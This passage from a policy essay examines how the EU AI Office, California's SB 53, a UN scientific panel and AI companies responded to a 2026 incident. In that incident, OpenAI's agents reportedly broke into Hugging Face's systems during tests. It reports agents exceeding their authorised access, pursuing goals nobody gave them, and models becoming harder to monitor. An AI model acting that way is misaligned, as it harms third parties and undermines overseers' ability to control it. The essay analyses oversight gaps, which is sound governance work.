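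Even at the low estimate, a two-year review cycle looks long. But the slowest processes in the table would have been too slow at the old pace too, so the acceleration worsens an existing problem.

### The European Union's response

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the AI Office has over developers of general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Office is meant to use them in sequence. First, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Finally, it can require a company to comply or to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

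The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The limit is 1 percent or 7.5 million euros for ignoring an information request or refusing access. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than 9 billion euros.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | 0 | OpenAI's agents begin the attack on Hugging Face |
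| July 30 | 19 | Anthropic discloses its own incidents |
| August 2 | 22 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| August 24 | 44 | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests to developers |
| September 11 | 62 | A Commission spokesman mentions the power to recall models |
| October 9 | 90 | The press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks |
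| November 24 | 136 | Further questions to both companies are public |
| December 4 | 146 | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may open in December or January |

The August requests went beyond the incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

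The tone then hardened, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as telling developers it was "high time" to get their house in order. The AI Office sent the later requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as well as about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

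Nearly five months after the attack began, the Commission had used only the mildest of its three powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can send a request, order an evaluation or open proceedings by itself, so no coalition was holding it up.

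Some of this delay is defensible. An order based on weak evidence may not survive in court, as the Swiss regulator found when judges revoked its write-off of Credit Suisse's bonds. The EU was also slow to enforce its earlier law on large online platforms. The biggest platforms' duties took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph thinks those early cases still made companies take the law more seriously.

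American pressure may also matter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an 890-million-euro fine on Google under a different law. Nobody has shown that such pressure slowed the AI cases, but campaign groups feared it would and urged the Commission just before August 2 to use its powers early.

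### Does the AI Act cover a test that went wrong?

The Act exempts research activities, and the agents were taking part in tests when they broke into other organisations' systems, so legal experts questioned in October whether the law applied. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

This is a more serious problem than slow paperwork. The Act's rules on general-purpose models mostly concern models that companies put on the market, but an agent can do damage before anyone releases it. If the narrow reading is right, the Commission's quick procedure does not apply before release. The Montreal Protocol had a similar limit, since its fast route covered only the chemicals on its list. Withdrawing a model from sale would not by itself stop a company from testing it internally, though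 an order to reduce a risk might, if the Act covers internal testing.

### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget, which the Parliament and the Council must agree on. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

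METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. As a rough guide, thirty-six people doing nothing else could run about fourteen such studies at once. That capacity is small but not hopeless, since only a few companies build frontier models. Enforcement takes more work than research, though, because officials must meet legal standards of proof, answer the company's lawyers and deal with developers who have less reason to cooperate than Anthropic did. They must also compete with AI companies for staff.

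The shortage of staff supports one of the few findings on which European experts agree. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics, campaigners and industry representatives in two rounds in 2024. The panel reached a consensus that whether AI rules stay useful as the technology changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' technical details or scope. The panel was small, included hardly anyone from industry, and answered two years before anybody had enforced the rules on general-purpose models. Still, more than three months of letters about a law already in force fit the panel's view better than the idea that better drafting would solve the problem.

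### California's second attempt

California's SB 53, the state's second attempt, took effect in January 2026, six months before the break-in. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to get an outside audit every year, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a violation that caused serious harm.

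Much of the AI industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. He then asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend an approach. Their final report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, built much of this into SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The bill still required outside audits that summer, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

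SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

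The result is roughly what the veto-player model would predict. If the bill had failed in 2025, there would have been no state law. That suited the companies that wanted the least change, and Newsom, whose signature the bill needed, had already shown that he would accept it. The final text moved towards those companies' position. In return, California had a law in force by the time of the incidents, and it has one advantage over the AI Act. Its framework requirement expressly covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets round the developer's oversight.

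But the reporting duty is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anybody could fall outside both definitions. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to some definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

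On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The central duty in SB 53 is narrower than that allegation, because a company can meet it by publishing a weak framework and following it. A lawsuit can also cover conduct that no regulator anticipated, but it comes after the harm and may take years.

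### What had to start from nothing

Companies made the fastest new commitments. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier models. As a first step, he committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same access, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right but said the details needed work. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its own models and gave the public six weeks to comment.

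These promises go further than the 2023 White House commitments in one respect, because an evaluator inside the company can see what it has not published. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that no company had described who outside it could stop anything. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can have access without authority. Its staff saw a great deal and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free computing credits. They could publish their main conclusions, but the company decided which evidence the public would see.

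The United Nations already had a body that could respond, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly had set up in August 2025. On September 21, 2026, the panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that halting this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It pointed to practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but cautioned that these might not be enough.

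The panel took 70 days from the end of the attack, which is quick for an international body. But the UN panel can only advise, whereas the Montreal Protocol's panels report to governments that have already agreed on a way to tighten the rules.

Governments have proposed several other bodies and agreements:

- Canada wants an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In November three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to support it.
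- Finland and Norway have proposed a monitoring body.
- Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. According to the prime minister's office, it will pursue the idea during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

All three were still proposals in early December 2026. The EU has also renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make one easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, acknowledged that this would take time.

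### Waiting for a wider agreement

The case for waiting is strongest where the hazard crosses borders. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur. A rule that binds only some developers also gives the others an advantage. Amodei and others gave their inability to slow their rivals as the reason for not slowing down alone. Rival states have sometimes agreed on sensitive subjects, as when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of each other's missile sites in 1987.

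Wider participation can also correct a mistaken diagnosis. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment and paid too little attention to corporate oversight and liability. If they are right, a quick rule based on the brief would mostly call for technical fixes, when ordinary law might have held the company responsible. Their objection is useful but probably draws too sharp a contrast, since a company can be careless about security and also have trained agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, and the panel's press release mentions both.

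A broad process does not guarantee independence either. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who financed the companies it was assessing. The pool of experts is also small. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the EU code's drafting groups, co-chairs the UN panel, and served on the council that published a European AI strategy in September. Relying on the same people saves time, but their shared blind spots may carry over from one document to the next.

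The obvious objection to waiting is that nobody knows how long it would take. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues considered greater citizen participation desirable but unlikely. Amodei also thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely. Companies will presumably keep training new models during the talks, so in practice waiting means accepting the existing rules.

### Acting first and consulting afterwards

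A regulator could instead order a halt at once and hear the arguments later, as the Swiss government does with its emergency ordinances. The AI Act comes close to this on paper. It also allows quicker bargaining than the code did. Before requiring measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Nobody has to assemble a coalition, because the negotiation involves a single company, under the threat of mandatory measures. The Commission had not announced any such commitments by early December.

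Whether to act early depends partly on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a temporary hold costs *c* if the danger turns out to be imaginary and prevents harm *h* if it is real, and the chance that it is real is *p*. The hold is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If a hold would cost 1 billion euros and the harm would be 20 billion, a 5 percent chance of the harm is enough to justify the hold. This reasoning favours acting early against large or irreversible harms. But it assumes that the hold works, and officials will rarely know its cost, the size of the harm or the probability. The company knows them better and has a reason to understate the danger.

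The other worry is that a regulator able to halt a model on suspicion could also use that power to favour a domestic company, punish a critic or win a trade dispute. Time limits and courts reduce this danger, though Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act suggests that an expiry date alone is weak protection.

The opposite risk is that the regulator never uses its power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed. The AI Office's first four months with enforcement powers do not yet show the same failure, but make excessive caution seem a more immediate danger than overreach.

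### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall by an amount chosen while markets were calm. Governments and companies could similarly agree in advance that a certain test result, incident or rate of AI progress requires a pause or an outside review, so that they would not have to negotiate again when it happens. Under the veto-player model, early agreement should also be easier, because nobody yet knows whom the trigger will hurt.

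Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows how hard it is to tell whether such a threshold has been crossed. In its August 2026 risk report, the company assessed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. For several months, then, the company and an outside reviewer with unusually good access could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

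A numerical trigger would not end such disputes. Suppose the rule required a review once progress reached 1.5 times its earlier pace. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is well above that, but its figure of 1.4 for all developers together is just below. Its estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Whoever chose the method would effectively decide whether the trigger had been met. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that such a rule moves discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger.

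They also expect companies to game any measure that matters. A developer could start the clock late or define a completed review so narrowly that it leaves out awkward questions. Their remedy is a supervisor who keeps the records and publishes every change to the counting rules. Sweden's pension brake suggests that a trigger could also be rewritten just before it takes effect, since the parties changed the brake's formula the first time it was about to cut pensions. And a trigger can only detect what its designers thought to measure. OpenAI's engineers had some signs of trouble in May, but an agreed measure would not necessarily have helped them understand the traffic.

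### One rule that one company can adopt alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that debates about AI stall because people try to settle every detail first. They compiled fifty older safeguards, such as the football referee, the ship's quarantine and the product recall, and found that almost every one began as a single rule adopted by one party without waiting for the rest. They would therefore ask each frontier developer to answer three questions in public:

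- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer must contain a named person, a date, a number and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has used or tested one. For the third question, the company would publish two figures for each new generation of model: how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step. A model that takes four months to build and six to check would not necessarily be unsafe. But if the company started the next one before finishing the review, it would carry unanswered questions forward, which the paper calls review debt.

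Publishing these answers would not require a treaty or a slowdown, and it would reveal little that competitors could use. Later, a contract would let an outside supervisor, paid from a fund shared by all the companies, halt certain actions, such as a very large training run or the use of agents outside a closed test environment. The contract's limits on training and release would take effect only once enough companies had signed, and legislation would follow.

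The proposal is modest enough to be feasible, but its history of safeguards is its weakest support. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected mechanisms that became famous, so their list largely leaves out single rules that one party adopted and everyone else ignored. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

They acknowledge that it could fail. They expect that every company will express support, that much of what companies publish will be impossible to check, and that investors will conclude the problem is solved. A company that can choose or dismiss its supervisor could also capture it. They recall that Enron paid the accountants who approved its books, and that the American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. The first company to publish its weaknesses may also lose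 customers to one that publishes nothing, unless buyers and investors reward the disclosure.

The White House commitments show a risk of relying on voluntary promises, since the public could not tell whether companies had kept them. Answers to the three questions are easier to check, because anyone can see when a name or date is missing. But a company facing a stop to years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and expect that only a statute will bind unwilling companies.
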